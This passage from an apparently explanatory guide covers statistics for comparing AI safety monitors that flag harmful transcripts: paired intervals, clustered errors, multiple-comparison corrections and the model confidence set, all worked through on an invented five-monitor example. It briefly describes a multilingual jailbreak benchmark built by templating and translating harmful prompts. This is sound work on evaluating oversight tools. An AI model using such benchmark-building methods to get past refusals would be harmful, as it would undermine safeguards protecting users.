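|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 8 and 6 | 2 | −5.7 to 9.6 | 0.79 | 0.61 |
| A and C | 9 and 5 | 4 | −3.7 to 11.6 | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| A and D | 14 and 5 | 9 | 0.2 to 17.5 | 0.064 | 0.041 |
| A and E | 22 and 4 | 18 | 8.1 to 27.2 | 0.0005 | 0.0003 |

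The team had decided that 5 points is the smallest difference that would matter. A's lead over E is almost certainly larger than that, but its lead over D could be anything from negligible to very large. The data are compatible with A being nearly 10 points better than B, and also with B being more than 5 points better than A. Showing that A and B are equivalent would take a different kind of test. The team also compared A with four other monitors after picking it because it scored highest, and none of the figures in the table correct for that.

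Instead of Bonett-Price, Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian interval for paired data. Their model gives each candidate a hidden score on each case, and the candidate succeeds when its score is above zero. The two candidates' scores on the same case are correlated. The method draws 10,000 combinations of the two success rates and the correlation from a prior, and weights each combination by how well it predicts the observed results. In their small-sample simulations, this interval had better coverage than the textbook and bootstrap intervals, but they did not compare it with Bonett-Price. Arawjo did, and the next table shows some of the results.

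| Paired interval, nominal 95% | Synthetic data, 30 cases | Synthetic data, 100 cases | Real data, 30 cases | Real data, 100 cases | Worst synthetic setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap (percentile) | 76.4% | 88.6% | 91.0% | 95.5% | 1.0% |
| Smooth bootstrap | 81.1% | 91.5% | 94.8% | 96.9% | 3.0% |
| Bayesian, paired | 98.0% | 95.7% | 96.6% | 96.2% | 89.0% |
| Bonett-Price | 98.3% | 96.7% | 97.5% | 96.8% | 91.7% |

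Arawjo prefers Bonett-Price to the Bayesian method because its worst case is better and it produces fewer false positives (1.2% of runs against 2.3%). But both rates are far below 5%, and Bonett-Price also detected fewer true differences (20.4% against 24.4%). On real data the two perform almost equally well. For a team with 100 test cases, the main advantages of Bonett-Price are that it fits on one line and always gives the same answer. Arawjo also reports that the Bayesian method gets worse beyond about 125 cases. This is probably because, with more data, only a few of the 10,000 random draws fit the results at all, so the interval depends on those few.

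The Bayesian approach can estimate how likely it is that A is better than B, which is what many people want to know. A simpler model than the one Bowyer and colleagues use is enough for a rough answer. If the prior treats every way of dividing the probability among the four possible outcomes (both catch, only A, only B, neither) as equally likely, the probability that A is truly better is about 70% against B and 98% against D. This prior doesn't account for the tendency of shortlisted monitors to be similar, so a team that believes its candidates are similar should be less confident than these figures suggest.

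Arawjo advises strongly against bootstrap intervals below 100 cases and notes that none of the variants reached 95% coverage on paired yes-or-no data even at 100. This is true of the synthetic data, which deliberately include extreme situations, such as one where only the second model succeeds in 52% of cases and only the first succeeds in none. On the real data, four of the five variants reached 95% at 100 cases, but at 15 cases all five fell short, with coverage between 78% and 90%. The bootstrap is thus risky when there are few discordant cases or when they all favor the same model. A team that uses it to account for uncertainty in the alarm thresholds when comparing candidates, where no simple formula is available, can expect the interval to be somewhat too narrow.

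### Graded scores, F1 and AUC

Small samples cause fewer problems when the loss can take values other than 0 and 1, as with the 1-to-5 grades that AI judges often give or the squared errors of risk models. For paired differences in continuous scores, Arawjo found that the plain t-interval, which is the textbook interval with a multiplier slightly larger than 1.96, had 94.9% coverage at 15 cases. For grades from 1 to 5, it had 94.2% coverage, but 74% in the worst case. Arawjo recommends a t-interval on a transformed scale for continuous scores, because it did best on a measure that combines width and coverage, and a Bayesian interval for grades, because it is narrower. As a significance test for both kinds of data, he suggests the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the differences by size and compares the ranks in favour of each candidate.

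These formulas don't apply to F1. Bowyer and colleagues instead put a uniform prior on the shares of catches, misses, false alarms and correct passes, update it with the observed counts, and compute F1 for each of 2,000 random draws. The interval is the middle 95% of the results. In their simulations, its coverage was close to correct, while bootstrap intervals were too narrow. The invented team would have to adapt the method because it fixed the numbers of harmful and harmless transcripts itself. It could draw the shares of the two monitors' four joint outcomes separately for harmful and harmless transcripts, then compute the difference in F1 from each draw.

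For two AUCs on the same cases, the standard method is DeLong's test. It uses the fact that the AUC is an average in two ways. For each harmful case, one can compute the share of harmless cases with a lower score. For each harmless case, one can compute the share of harmful cases with a higher score. Both sets of shares average to the AUC. DeLong's test takes the differences between the two monitors' shares, case by case, and combines their variances:

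SE² = (variance of the differences over harmful cases)/m + (variance of the differences over harmless cases)/n

Here m is the number of harmful cases and n is the number of harmless ones. The test divides the difference in AUC by this standard error and compares the result with a normal distribution.

With few harmful cases, the first term dominates. Suppose there are 20 harmful and 1,000 harmless cases, and the differences have a standard deviation of 0.15 in both groups. The standard error is 0.034, and it is still 0.034 with 10,000 harmless cases. The normal approximation is also doubtful when it is based on 20 values. If both monitors rank every harmful case above every harmless one, all the shares are 1 and the standard error is zero, the same problem the textbook interval has.

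### Test cases that come in families

All the methods so far assume that the test cases are independent. Safety test sets often break this assumption, because varying an attack takes much less work than thinking of a new one. Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *How I Aligned Your Model*, turned 200 harmful English prompts into a benchmark of 216,486 prompts in 60 languages. They replaced the harmful phrases in each prompt with labelled slots, translated the resulting template, and filled the slots in different ways, which gave up to 15 harmful variants of each prompt in each language.

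If a model fails on 10% of such prompts, the standard error for 216,486 independent cases is 0.06 percentage points. If all the variants of a prompt always succeeded or failed together, there would effectively be only 200 cases, and the standard error would be 2.1 points. The actual standard error is somewhere between these two figures. One of the models, Olmo, complied with none of the 200 original English prompts but with 13.7% of the translated variants on average, so the variants do add information. When Neuwinger and colleagues divided their other, larger collection into training and test data, they kept all variants of the test prompts out of the training set.

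Clustered standard errors, which Miller borrowed from the social sciences for language-model evaluations, measure how much the variants move together. For a paired comparison, the calculation has three steps:

1. Subtract the average difference from each test case's difference d.
2. Add up the results within each family, and square each family's total.
3. Add up the squares, take the square root, and divide by the number of test cases.

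The clustered standard error is close to the ordinary one if the cases in a family are unrelated, because their deviations partly cancel out. If the cases always deviate in the same direction, each family counts as one observation. Miller calculated both standard errors for Anthropic models on three benchmarks. On DROP, which has many questions about each passage of text, the clustered standard error was three times the ordinary one, so the 9,622 questions gave only about as much precision as 1,000 independent ones. It was 1.9 times as large on MGSM, a set of maths questions in several languages, and only 1.1 times as large on RACE-H, another reading test.

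Suppose the invented team's 100 transcripts had come from 20 attack scenarios with five variants each. The 14 transcripts that only A caught were all the variants of two scenarios and four of a third, and the 5 that only D caught were all the variants of another. The difference is still 9 points, but the clustered standard error is 9.3 points instead of 4.3. A now leads on three scenarios and D on one. McNemar's test would still give p = 0.041 or 0.064, because it treats the 19 transcripts as independent. The team could instead toss a coin for each scenario and, if it lands heads, swap A's and D's verdicts on all its variants. Of the 16 ways to do this for the four scenarios where A and D differ, 10 produce a gap of at least 9 transcripts, so p = 0.63.

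With only a handful of families, the clustered standard error is unreliable too. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, it gave incorrect coverage in small samples, and only a Bayesian model with a separate success rate for each family gave correct coverage. Their model applies to the score of a single candidate. For the difference between two candidates, tossing a coin for each family, as above, is simple and makes no assumption about how strongly the variants are related.

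Whether variants belong to one family depends on what the team wants to know. If future attackers will use the same 20 scenarios in new wordings, the scenarios are fixed and the wordings are the sample. If attackers will invent new scenarios, which seems more likely, the sample size is closer to 20 than to 100.

Repeated runs are an extreme case of the same thing. A monitor based on a prompted language model may give different verdicts on the same transcript, so a team might run it three times on each of 100 transcripts. The 300 verdicts still cover only 100 test cases. Miller splits the variance of a score into two parts, one from the choice of test cases and one from the randomness of the answers, and repeated runs shrink only the second. In his example, the probability of success varies uniformly between 0 and 1 from case to case. Two runs then reduce the total variance by a third and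 four runs by half, and no number of runs can reduce it by more than two thirds. The team should average the runs for each transcript and treat the averages as the data. The losses can then fall between 0 and 1, so the methods for graded scores replace McNemar's test.

Lowering the model's temperature, the setting that controls how much its answers vary, can remove the randomness, but Miller advises against it unless the team wants to study the model at the new setting. The change can shift the average score and widen the differences between cases. In his example, where the cases' chances of success are spread evenly between 0 and 1, every case becomes a certain success or a certain failure, and the variance from the choice of cases triples. The team should therefore test a monitor at the temperature it will use in deployment.

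The hypothetical team took each of its 100 transcripts from a different scenario and ran each monitor once per transcript, at its deployment settings, so the team can treat the transcripts as independent.

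## Correct for the number of comparisons

A 5% error level applies to a single test. When a team tests every pair among k equally good candidates, it runs k(k−1)/2 tests, each with a 5% risk of a false claim. The five monitors make 10 pairs, and the sixteen candidates that Kramár and colleagues compared would make 120. If 10 tests were independent, the probability of at least one false claim would be 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. This probability is the family-wise error rate, where the family is the set of comparisons a team makes to answer one question.

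Pairwise comparisons overlap, which somewhat lowers the chance of at least one false claim. A candidate with a lucky sample gains on all its rivals at once, so false claims tend to occur together. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, ran 2,000 simulations of four equally good models answering the same 400 questions. Tests on the six pairs produced at least one false claim in 19.2% of the runs, against 26.5% for six independent tests. The overlap alone explains this gap, though Mandujano Reyes links it to the correlation of 0.5 that the simulation built into the models' scores. With normally distributed scores, the rate is about 20% for four equal candidates and 29% for five, whatever the correlation between their scores, as long as it is the same for every pair.

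The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the error level by the number of comparisons. In the simulation it reduced the rate of false claims to 4.2%. Mandujano Reyes also compared six real language models on 1,497 questions from MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, where their accuracies ranged from 23.8% to 29.1%. The correction reduced the number of significantly different pairs from five of 15 to three. The other two differences may still be real, since a correction only raises the evidence a claim needs. One of the remaining three was borderline, because a second, equally defensible statistical model gave it a p-value of 0.0034, just above the cutoff of 0.0033.

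### Comparing only with the leader

A team can correct for four comparisons instead of ten if it compares only A with each of the other monitors and chose A as the reference before the test, for instance because it already uses A. This doesn't work in the example, because the team chose A for having the highest score in the same data.

Suppose again that all five monitors are equally good. The largest of the ten gaps is always between the highest and lowest scorers, so a team that compares only the highest scorer with the other four will still see it. That team therefore makes a false claim 29% of the time, as often as a team that tests every pair. A Bonferroni correction for four comparisons would reduce this to about 9%. To get to 5%, the team has to correct for all ten pairs, including the six it didn't test. *The Model Confidence Set* (Hansen, Lunde and Nason, 2011) makes the general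 point that uncorrected p-values from many pairwise comparisons don't have their usual meaning.

### Four ways to control the family-wise error rate

The Bonferroni correction makes no assumption about how the tests are related. The probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities. Ten tests at 0.5% each therefore have at most a 5% chance of producing any false claim, though this bound is often loose.

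Holm's procedure also works under any dependence between the tests and never finds less than Bonferroni:

1. Sort the m p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the smallest with 0.05/m, the next with 0.05/(m−1), the next with 0.05/(m−2), and so on.
3. Stop at the first p-value above its cutoff. Every pair before that point differs significantly, and no later pair does.

The chance of rejecting any true null hypothesis stays at or below 5% even though the cutoffs grow. Suppose that t of the m null hypotheses are true. Before the procedure first rejects a true one, it can have rejected at most the m − t false ones, so the cutoff at that point is at most 0.05/t. A false rejection therefore requires at least one of the t true hypotheses to have a p-value below 0.05/t, and by the Bonferroni argument the chance of that is at most 5%.

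Shaffer's procedure follows the same steps but can use larger cutoffs, because the hypotheses in a pairwise comparison are logically related. If A and E have different detection rates, then B can't equal both of them, and neither can C or D. So one false null hypothesis among the ten makes at least three others false, which leaves at most six that can be true. After the first rejection, the cutoff goes straight from 0.05/10 to 0.05/6. The procedure needs no further assumptions, but it improves on Holm only when the team compares candidates with each other rather than with one benchmark.

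The table applies the three procedures to the exact McNemar p-values for the five monitors.

| Pair | Exact p | Bonferroni cutoff | Holm cutoff | Shaffer cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and E | 0.0005 | 0.005 | 0.0050 | 0.0050 |
| B and E | 0.0025 | 0.005 | 0.0056 | 0.0083 |
| C and E | 0.0094 | 0.005 | 0.0063 | 0.0083 |
| A and D | 0.064 | 0.005 | 0.0071 | 0.0083 |
| D and E | 0.12 | 0.005 | 0.0083 | 0.0083 |
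| B and D | 0.17 | 0.005 | 0.0100 | 0.0125 |
| C and D | 0.36 | 0.005 | 0.0125 | 0.0125 |
| A and C | 0.42 | 0.005 | 0.0167 | 0.0167 |
| A and B | 0.79 | 0.005 | 0.0250 | 0.0250 |
| B and C | 0.79 | 0.005 | 0.0500 | 0.0500 |

Under Holm's method, the first two pairs are significant and the third is not, so at the 5% level the team has shown only that A and B are better than E. Bonferroni's and Shaffer's methods support the same two claims. C's lead over E would have been significant if it had been the only comparison, but its p-value is 0.0011 above Shaffer's threshold. With the mid-p version of McNemar's test, the p-value would be 0.0059, which is significant under Holm's method. This is another reason to name the test in the plan.

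The fourth procedure, Romano-Wolf, estimates from the data how strongly the comparisons overlap. In its bootstrap form it goes like this:

1. For each pair, divide the observed difference by its standard error and ignore the sign.
2. Draw 100 transcripts with replacement, keeping all five verdicts on a transcript together. For each pair, subtract the observed difference from the resampled one, so that the result reflects only sampling error, and divide by the standard error. Record the largest of the ten results, again ignoring signs.
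3. Repeat this several thousand times. The value that only 5% of the recorded maxima exceed is the cutoff, and every pair above it differs significantly.
4. Remove those pairs, find a new cutoff from the maxima over the remaining ones, and continue until no further pair passes.

If two comparisons nearly always rise and fall together, including both hardly raises the maximum, so the cutoff is lower than Bonferroni's. But the procedure assumes that resampling reproduces the joint behaviour of the differences, which is doubtful in very small samples. It also requires all five verdicts on every transcript, whereas the other three corrections need only the counts of discordant cases.

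The gain over Bonferroni would usually be small. For large samples, Bonferroni requires the largest of ten differences to exceed 2.81 standard errors. Tukey's test, an older method that uses a formula instead of the bootstrap, requires 2.73 for five candidates with equal variances and equal correlations. C's lead over E is 14/√26, or 2.75 standard errors when the standard error is calculated assuming the two are truly equal. It would therefore pass Tukey's test and fail Bonferroni's, but few results fall between the two thresholds. Mandujano Reyes warns that Tukey's guarantee is exact only for balanced data with independent errors, and recommends Holm or Bonferroni when an exact guarantee matters for clustered questions.

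Intervals need a correction too. For samples below 100, Arawjo recommends Šidák's correction, which gives each of m intervals a coverage of 0.95^(1/m). For ten intervals, that is 99.5%, or 2.80 standard errors on either side. This widens the Bonett-Price interval for A's lead over E from 8.1–27.2 points to 4.0–31.3 points. The team can still say that A is better than E, but no longer that the difference exceeds the 5 points it cares about.

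### Which correction to use in a small sample

Arawjo tested the corrections in simulations of 3 to 20 candidates. The table shows the results for yes-or-no data. Power here means the share of runs in which the truly best candidate differed significantly from every other candidate, which is a demanding standard.

| Correction | False claims, synthetic data | Power, synthetic data | False claims, real data | Power, real data |
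|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bonferroni | 2.3% | 21.0% | 2.0% | 12.0% |
| Holm | 2.3% | 21.9% | 2.0% | 13.4% |
| Shaffer | 2.3% | 22.8% | 2.0% | 15.1% |
| Romano-Wolf | 3.5% | 22.8% | 4.2% | 14.3% |

Arawjo's package evalstats uses Romano-Wolf for 30 or more test cases and Shaffer for fewer. On real data with 10 cases, Romano-Wolf produced false claims in 7.8% of runs, and it becomes stable only above about 20 cases. Even with 30 or more cases, Arawjo recommends Shaffer for all comparisons if any candidate has fewer than five cases of its rarer outcome, such as a monitor with only three misses, because a resample may contain few or no misses. The invented team has 100 transcripts and at least 12 misses per monitor, so evalstats would use Romano-Wolf.

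Still, these averages give a team with yes-or-no verdicts little reason to prefer Romano-Wolf. Shaffer had the same power on synthetic data and slightly more on real data, and anyone can check it by hand. Using some correction matters far more than which one the team picks.

A correction can also change the result in a large sample. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) describes a Python library for such comparisons and uses it to recheck a published ranking of nine language models on MMLU, a test with 14,042 questions. After a Holm correction for all 36 pairs, three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking (0.8, 1.0 and 1.3 percentage points) were not significant. An uncorrected test would give all three p-values between 0.01 and 0.03.

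The three ties may well not be real. Only the models' total scores were public, so Chandrahas had to treat the scores as if each model had answered different questions, and therefore calls three an upper bound on the number of ties. A correlation of about 0.1 between the models' answers would be enough to make all three gaps significant in a paired test. The standard errors for the six models that Mandujano Reyes compared imply a correlation of nearly 0.4.

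### Controlling the share of false claims instead

Under family-wise control, even one false claim among a hundred counts as a failure. The false discovery rate is the expected share of false claims among the claims a team makes, counted as zero if it makes none. Keeping it at 5% allows about one claim in twenty to be wrong on average.

The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure sorts the p-values as Holm does, but compares the p-value in position i with 0.05 × i/m. It finds the last p-value below its cutoff and declares a difference for every pair up to that position, even if some earlier p-values were above their cutoffs. For the ten monitor pairs, the first four cutoffs are 0.005, 0.010, 0.015 and 0.020. The third p-value, 0.0094 for C and E, is below 0.015, and no later p-value is below its cutoff. The team would therefore claim that A, B and C are all better than E.

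The original proof for the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure covers only independent tests, and a later one extends it to some kinds of positive dependence. Pairwise comparisons don't strictly meet either condition, because a lucky sample for B increases its lead over C and shrinks A's lead over B. A stricter version, Benjamini-Yekutieli, is valid under any dependence. It divides every cutoff by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m, where m is the number of comparisons. For ten comparisons the divisor is 2.93, and the difference between C and E is again not significant.

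If all candidates are equally good, every claimed difference is false, so the false discovery rate equals the family-wise error rate. When some differences are real, the two rates differ. Controlling the false discovery rate then allows more false discoveries as the number of true ones grows, which gives it more power. In Arawjo's synthetic yes-or-no data, Benjamini-Hochberg found the best candidate in 26.0% of runs, but he includes it only for reference because it controls the false discovery rate rather than the family-wise error rate.

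The choice between controlling the false discovery rate and the family-wise error rate depends on what happens after the test. A team that has tried 200 probe designs and will retest the promising ones on new transcripts can tolerate a few false leads, so it can control the false discovery rate. A team that will retire a monitor based on a single comparison should control the family-wise error rate. If it has five candidates and makes perhaps two or three claims, one wrong claim could lead to a bad decision, even if only one claim in twenty is false on average.

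### One test for all the candidates

An omnibus test checks whether the candidates differ at all, without identifying which ones differ. Its null hypothesis is that all of them are equally good, and because it is a single test, it needs no correction.

Repeated-measures ANOVA splits the variation in the losses into differences between candidates, differences between test cases, and the remainder. It then compares the differences between candidates with the remainder. Like pairing, this removes the differences between test cases from the comparison. On the six real models, Mandujano Reyes found a p-value of 0.0005 with this test and 0.013 with an ordinary ANOVA that did not account for which question each loss came from.

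For yes-or-no results, the usual omnibus test is Cochran's Q. A team can calculate it from the pairwise table alone:

Q = (k − 1) × (sum of the squared differences between totals) / (total number of discordant cases)

Both sums run over all pairs. For two candidates, Q reduces to the large-sample version of McNemar's test. For the five monitors, the squared differences add up to 1,036 and the discordant cases to 204, so Q = 4 × 1,036/204 = 20.3. If all five were equally good, Q would follow roughly a chi-squared distribution with k − 1 = 4 degrees of freedom, which gives p = 0.0004. The monitors differ, but the team can't conclude from Q that E is the reason.

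Some analysts run an omnibus test first and, if it is significant, run uncorrected pairwise tests. This protects against false claims only when all the candidates are equal. If E is much worse than four equally good monitors, the omnibus test will nearly always be significant, and the tests on the six pairs among the other four then have a 20% chance of producing at least one false claim. Mandujano Reyes recommends a corrected procedure after the omnibus test. The Holm and Shaffer corrections are also valid without an omnibus test.

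The Friedman test ranks the candidates within each test case and compares their average ranks. It suits scores that are far from normally distributed. On yes-or-no data, the Friedman test adjusted for ties is the same as Cochran's Q. The usual follow-up is Nemenyi's test, which finds a significant difference between two candidates if their average ranks are more than q√(k(k+1)/6n) apart, where k is the number of candidates, n is the number of test cases, and q is Tukey's cutoff (2.73 for five candidates).

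Nemenyi's test works badly for monitors because its formula assumes few ties, and on most transcripts all or nearly all of the monitors give the same verdict. For the invented team, the required gap is 0.61 ranks, or 24 points in detection rate. A and E are only 0.45 ranks apart, so the test finds no significant differences, even though Q has a p-value of 0.0004. In Arawjo's simulations on synthetic yes-or-no data, the Friedman-Nemenyi combination also made practically no false claims but found the best candidate in only 7.8% of runs.

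### Testing against a fixed benchmark

Sometimes the question is whether any of the new candidates beats the one already in use. White's reality check answers it with one test:

1. Calculate each new candidate's average advantage over the benchmark, and take the largest.
2. Resample the test cases. From each candidate's resampled advantage, subtract the one observed, as if every candidate were exactly as good as the benchmark, and take the largest again.
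3. Repeat this many times. The p-value is the share of resamples in which the largest advantage is at least as big as the observed one.

The second step corrects for the best of many candidates looking good by luck. But it treats candidates that are much worse than the benchmark as if they were equal to it, so each one adds noise to the maximum. Including a dozen bad prompts could therefore keep a team from detecting a real improvement.

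Hansen's test of superior predictive ability makes two changes. It divides each advantage by its standard error, so that erratic candidates don't dominate the maximum. And if a candidate trails the benchmark by more than √(2 log log n) standard errors, the test leaves it at its observed disadvantage in step 2, where it rarely affects the maximum. With 100 cases, the limit is 1.75 standard errors. If C were the monitor in use, E would trail it by 2.9, so the test would leave E at its disadvantage. Neither test would show an improvement on C, because A leads it by only 1.1 standard errors, which would not be significant even if A were the only candidate. The bootstrap that Hansen and colleagues use to build model confidence sets also takes many of its ideas from White's work.

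A significant result in either test means that at least one candidate beats the benchmark. To find out which ones do, a team can apply the Romano-Wolf procedure to only the comparisons against the benchmark.

### When no result could be significant

Some tests have a smallest possible p-value, and a correction can raise it above 5%. *From Causal Plausibility to Causal Reliability* (Kumar, Adl Zarabi and colleagues, 2026) compares four ways of measuring how confident language models are in their answers about whether one thing directly causes another. It uses the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, with one score per method on each of six datasets. The most extreme result is that one method beats another on all six. If the two methods were equally good, one or the other would win all six with probability 2/2⁶, or 0.031, so no p-value can be lower.

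Four methods make six pairs, and the Holm correction multiplies the smallest p-value by six. That p-value could not be lower than 0.03125 here, so the lowest possible adjusted value was 0.1875, which Kumar and colleagues reported. They knew the number of pairs and datasets before collecting any data and could have worked out that no pairwise difference would be significant at the 5% level. Eight datasets would have been enough to make a significant difference possible.

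The methods were easy to separate. For the smaller language models, agreement between different models was the best of the four methods at telling right answers from wrong ones on all six datasets, and the confidence a model stated in words was always the worst. The published p-values imply a Friedman statistic of about 17, with p below 0.001. Nemenyi's test would also have separated the best method from the worst, because these scores are rarely tied. A team that expects few datasets or test cases should check when planning that its chosen combination of test and correction can reach significance.

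To reach significance, the exact McNemar test also needs a minimum number of discordant cases, all favoring the same candidate. That minimum is 6 for a single comparison, and a Bonferroni correction raises it to 9 for five candidates and 16 for fifty. Two good monitors that each miss only a handful of transcripts may not produce that many discordant cases.

The number of random shuffles limits how small a reported p-value can be, regardless of the test cases. With 9,999 shuffles, the smallest possible value is 1/10,000. This is why the significant gaps between neighbours in Chandrahas's reanalysis all have the same adjusted value of 0.0036, which is 36 times 0.0001. With 1,225 pairs, the same number of shuffles could never give a significant result under Holm. Running more shuffles solves this problem and requires only more computing time.

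### Is the loss of power too high a price?

The main objection to correcting for multiple comparisons is that small samples already have too little power, and a correction removes much of it. If the true performance of A and D exactly matched the table of the five monitors, a new sample of 100 transcripts would show a significant difference between them a little more than half the time without a correction, and less than a quarter of the time with Bonferroni for ten comparisons (both figures use a normal approximation). For a safety team, missing a real difference can be a worse mistake than reporting a false one, because it may leave a weak monitor in place.

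A more basic objection is that family-wise control guards against claiming a difference between candidates that are equal, but hardly anyone believes that two differently built monitors have exactly the same detection rate. If every null hypothesis is false, no such false claim can occur, so there is nothing to correct for.

Correction still helps if, as the second objection holds, no two monitors are exactly equal. When the true differences are tiny, uncorrected tests on five monitors produce at least one significant result in nearly 29% of samples, and about half of those results favor the worse monitor. A team that acts on one of those would mistakenly replace a monitor with a slightly worse one.

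A team can make up for the lost power by adding test cases, and the number it needs grows slowly with the number of comparisons. To keep the power at 80%, it needs about 70% more cases for ten comparisons than for one, and about three times as many for 1,225. It can also set a higher error level in the plan if missed differences would do more harm than false claims. At 10%, C's lead over E would have been significant under Holm's method.

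The most effective remedy is to make fewer comparisons. Suppose E is the monitor in use, and the team plans to test only whether each of the other four is better. With four comparisons, Holm's first three cutoffs are 0.0125, 0.0167 and 0.025. The p-values for A, B and C are each below their cutoff, so the team can claim that all three beat E, one more than it could when it tested every pair on the same data. In exchange, it can no longer make a claim about A against B, which 100 transcripts could not have settled anyway.

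## Eliminate candidates step by step: the model confidence set

Corrected pairwise tests show which monitors differ, but the team in the example mainly needs to know which monitors it can drop. To drop E, it only has to show that some other monitor is better. Once E is gone, the four comparisons that involve E no longer matter. The model confidence set therefore retests only the remaining candidates after each elimination.

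Hansen and colleagues developed the procedure for economic models and forecasts, but it only needs a loss for every candidate on every test case. They compare the surviving set to a confidence interval. A model confidence set is large when the data contain little information, just as a confidence interval is wide.

How many methods can be eliminated depends on how well the cases separate them, as well as on the number of cases. In one of their applications, they compared 19 methods of forecasting US consumer price inflation. On the 168 months from 1970 to 1983, when inflation rose and fell sharply, seven methods survived at 75% confidence. On the 153 calmer months that followed, 18 survived. Similarly, a transcript that all five monitors catch doesn't help to separate them.

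### The procedure and its guarantee

For candidates i and j, the loss difference on test case t is d_ij,t = L_i,t − L_j,t. Its long-run average, μ_ij, is positive if i is worse than j. The set of best candidates contains every i with μ_ij ≤ 0 for all other candidates j. It usually has one member, but has several if candidates tie for best.

The procedure has four steps:

1. Start with all the candidates.
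2. Test the null hypothesis that every candidate in the current set has the same expected loss, at error level α. This is the equivalence test.
3. If the test doesn't reject the hypothesis, stop. The current set is the model confidence set.
4. If it does, use the elimination rule to remove one candidate, and return to step 2.

The guarantee requires three properties in large samples: the test rejects a true null hypothesis with probability at most α, it always detects a false one, and the elimination rule never removes a best candidate while worse ones remain. Hansen and colleagues prove that the final set then contains all the best candidates with probability at least 1 − α, and that the chance of any inferior candidate surviving goes to zero as the sample grows. If there is only one best candidate, the probability that it alone survives goes to 1, because the procedure never removes the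 last candidate.

### Why the errors do not add up

Comparing five candidates can require four tests. If each test had a 10% risk of a false rejection and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false rejection would be 34%.

As long as the set contains an inferior candidate, the null hypothesis is false, and rejecting it is correct. The only possible mistake is to remove one of the best candidates instead, which practically never happens with enough data. The null hypothesis first becomes true when only the best candidates are left, and the test then rejects it at most 10% of the time. If it doesn't reject, the procedure stops with all the best candidates still in the set. If it does, the procedure has made an error, but further errors don't affect the family-wise error rate, which is the probability of making at least one. That rate is therefore at most 10%, however many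 tests came before. A team that kept testing after a non-rejection, hoping to remove one more monitor, would lose this guarantee.

With 100 transcripts, the procedure could well remove the best monitor while a slightly worse one is still in the set. Hansen and colleagues also prove a theorem for finite samples. If, in every possible set, the chance of rejecting and then removing one of the best is at most α, the final set contains all the best with probability at least 1 − α. Their proof concerns the first test that would remove one of the best. But that test can differ from sample to sample, so the risks from several sets could in principle add up to more than α. The hand-worked version below avoids this in a simple way.

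### Two test statistics and their elimination rules

Hansen and colleagues propose two statistics for the equivalence test. Both use differences divided by their standard errors.

- **T-R** looks at pairs. For each pair it divides the average loss difference by its standard error, which gives t_ij, and takes the largest value regardless of sign. The rule removes the loser of that pair.
- **T-max** compares each candidate with the average of the current set. It divides the candidate's excess loss by its standard error and takes the largest value. The rule removes the candidate with that value.

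Among the five monitors, T-R is 3.8 and comes from comparing A with E. T-max is 3.4 and comes from comparing E with the average monitor. E misses 30% of the transcripts, and the average monitor misses 18.6%. Both rules would remove E first.

The elimination rule has to match the test. Suppose a test rejects because A is clearly better than E, but the rule removes whichever monitor costs most to run. The rejection is no evidence against the removed monitor, which could be A. Hansen and colleagues therefore require coherency, which means that the chance of rejecting and then removing one of the best candidates must be no higher than the chance of rejecting if all the candidates were equal. They show that T-R and T-max meet this condition when each is used with its own rule.

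This excludes some powerful tests. Cochran's Q, for example, adds up the differences between all the monitors, so it can be significant without showing which monitor is worse. To use such a test, a team would also have to test subsets of the candidates before removing any. *Choosing the Best Volatility Models* (Hansen, Lunde and Nason, 2003) had still combined the T-R test with the elimination rule of T-max.

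T-max also has a weakness. If one candidate is much better than nine equal ones, each of the nine is only slightly worse than the average of all ten, so T-max gives little evidence against them. T-R compares them directly with the best one and measures the full gap. T-R is therefore the better choice for a team that hopes one of its monitors will stand out.

### The bootstrap and the MCS p-values

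How large T-R must be to eliminate a candidate depends on how strongly the candidates' losses are correlated. The bootstrap estimates this threshold from the data, with almost the same calculation as the first step of the Romano-Wolf procedure. It draws at least 1,000 resamples, subtracts the observed differences from the differences in each resample, and records the largest standardised difference that remains. The standard error for each pair in T-R comes from the spread of that pair's differences across the resamples. The p-value is the share of resamples in which the recorded maximum is at least as large as the original T-R. If it is below α, the procedure removes the worse candidate in the most clearly separated pair and repeats the calculation for the remaining candidates with the same resamples.

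Economic data are correlated over time, so Hansen and colleagues resample blocks of consecutive periods. A team whose transcripts come in families should resample whole families for the same reason.

The procedure can also give every candidate an MCS p-value, which is the largest p-value among all the tests up to and including the one that would remove that candidate. A candidate belongs to the set at level α exactly when its MCS p-value is at least α. The table is a shortened version of an illustration by Hansen and colleagues.

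| Order of removal | p-value of the test | MCS p-value |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Second | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Third | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Fourth | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Fifth | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Sixth | 0.04 | 0.07 |
| Last | 1.00 | 1.00 |

At the 5% level, the procedure removes four candidates and stops at the fifth test. The sixth candidate stays in the set even though its own test has a p-value of 0.04, because the procedure stops before reaching that test. By convention, the last candidate always has an MCS p-value of 1, which doesn't mean it is certainly the best. Likewise, a value of 0.07 doesn't mean a 7% chance of being the best.

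### The five monitors by hand

A team can run the whole procedure without a bootstrap by using exact McNemar tests with a Bonferroni correction. For each set of candidates, it finds the pair with the smallest p-value and multiplies that p-value by the number of pairs. If the result is below α, it removes the candidate that did worse in that pair.

The invented team uses a 10% level, which gives the surviving set 90% confidence. The five monitors form ten pairs, and the smallest p-value is 0.00053, for A and E. Multiplied by ten, it is 0.005, which is below 0.10, so the team eliminates E. The remaining four monitors form six pairs, and the smallest p-value is now 0.064, for A and D. Multiplied by six, it is 0.38, which is above 0.10, so the procedure stops and A, B, C and D survive.

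The next table shows the MCS p-values. The last column uses T-R with a normal approximation that treats all pairs of monitors as equally correlated.

| Monitor | MCS p-value, exact tests with Bonferroni | MCS p-value, T-R |
|---|---|---|
| E | 0.005 | below 0.01 |
| D | 0.38 | 0.15 |
| C | 1.00 | 0.53 |
| B | 1.00 | 0.59 |
| A | 1.00 | 1.00 |

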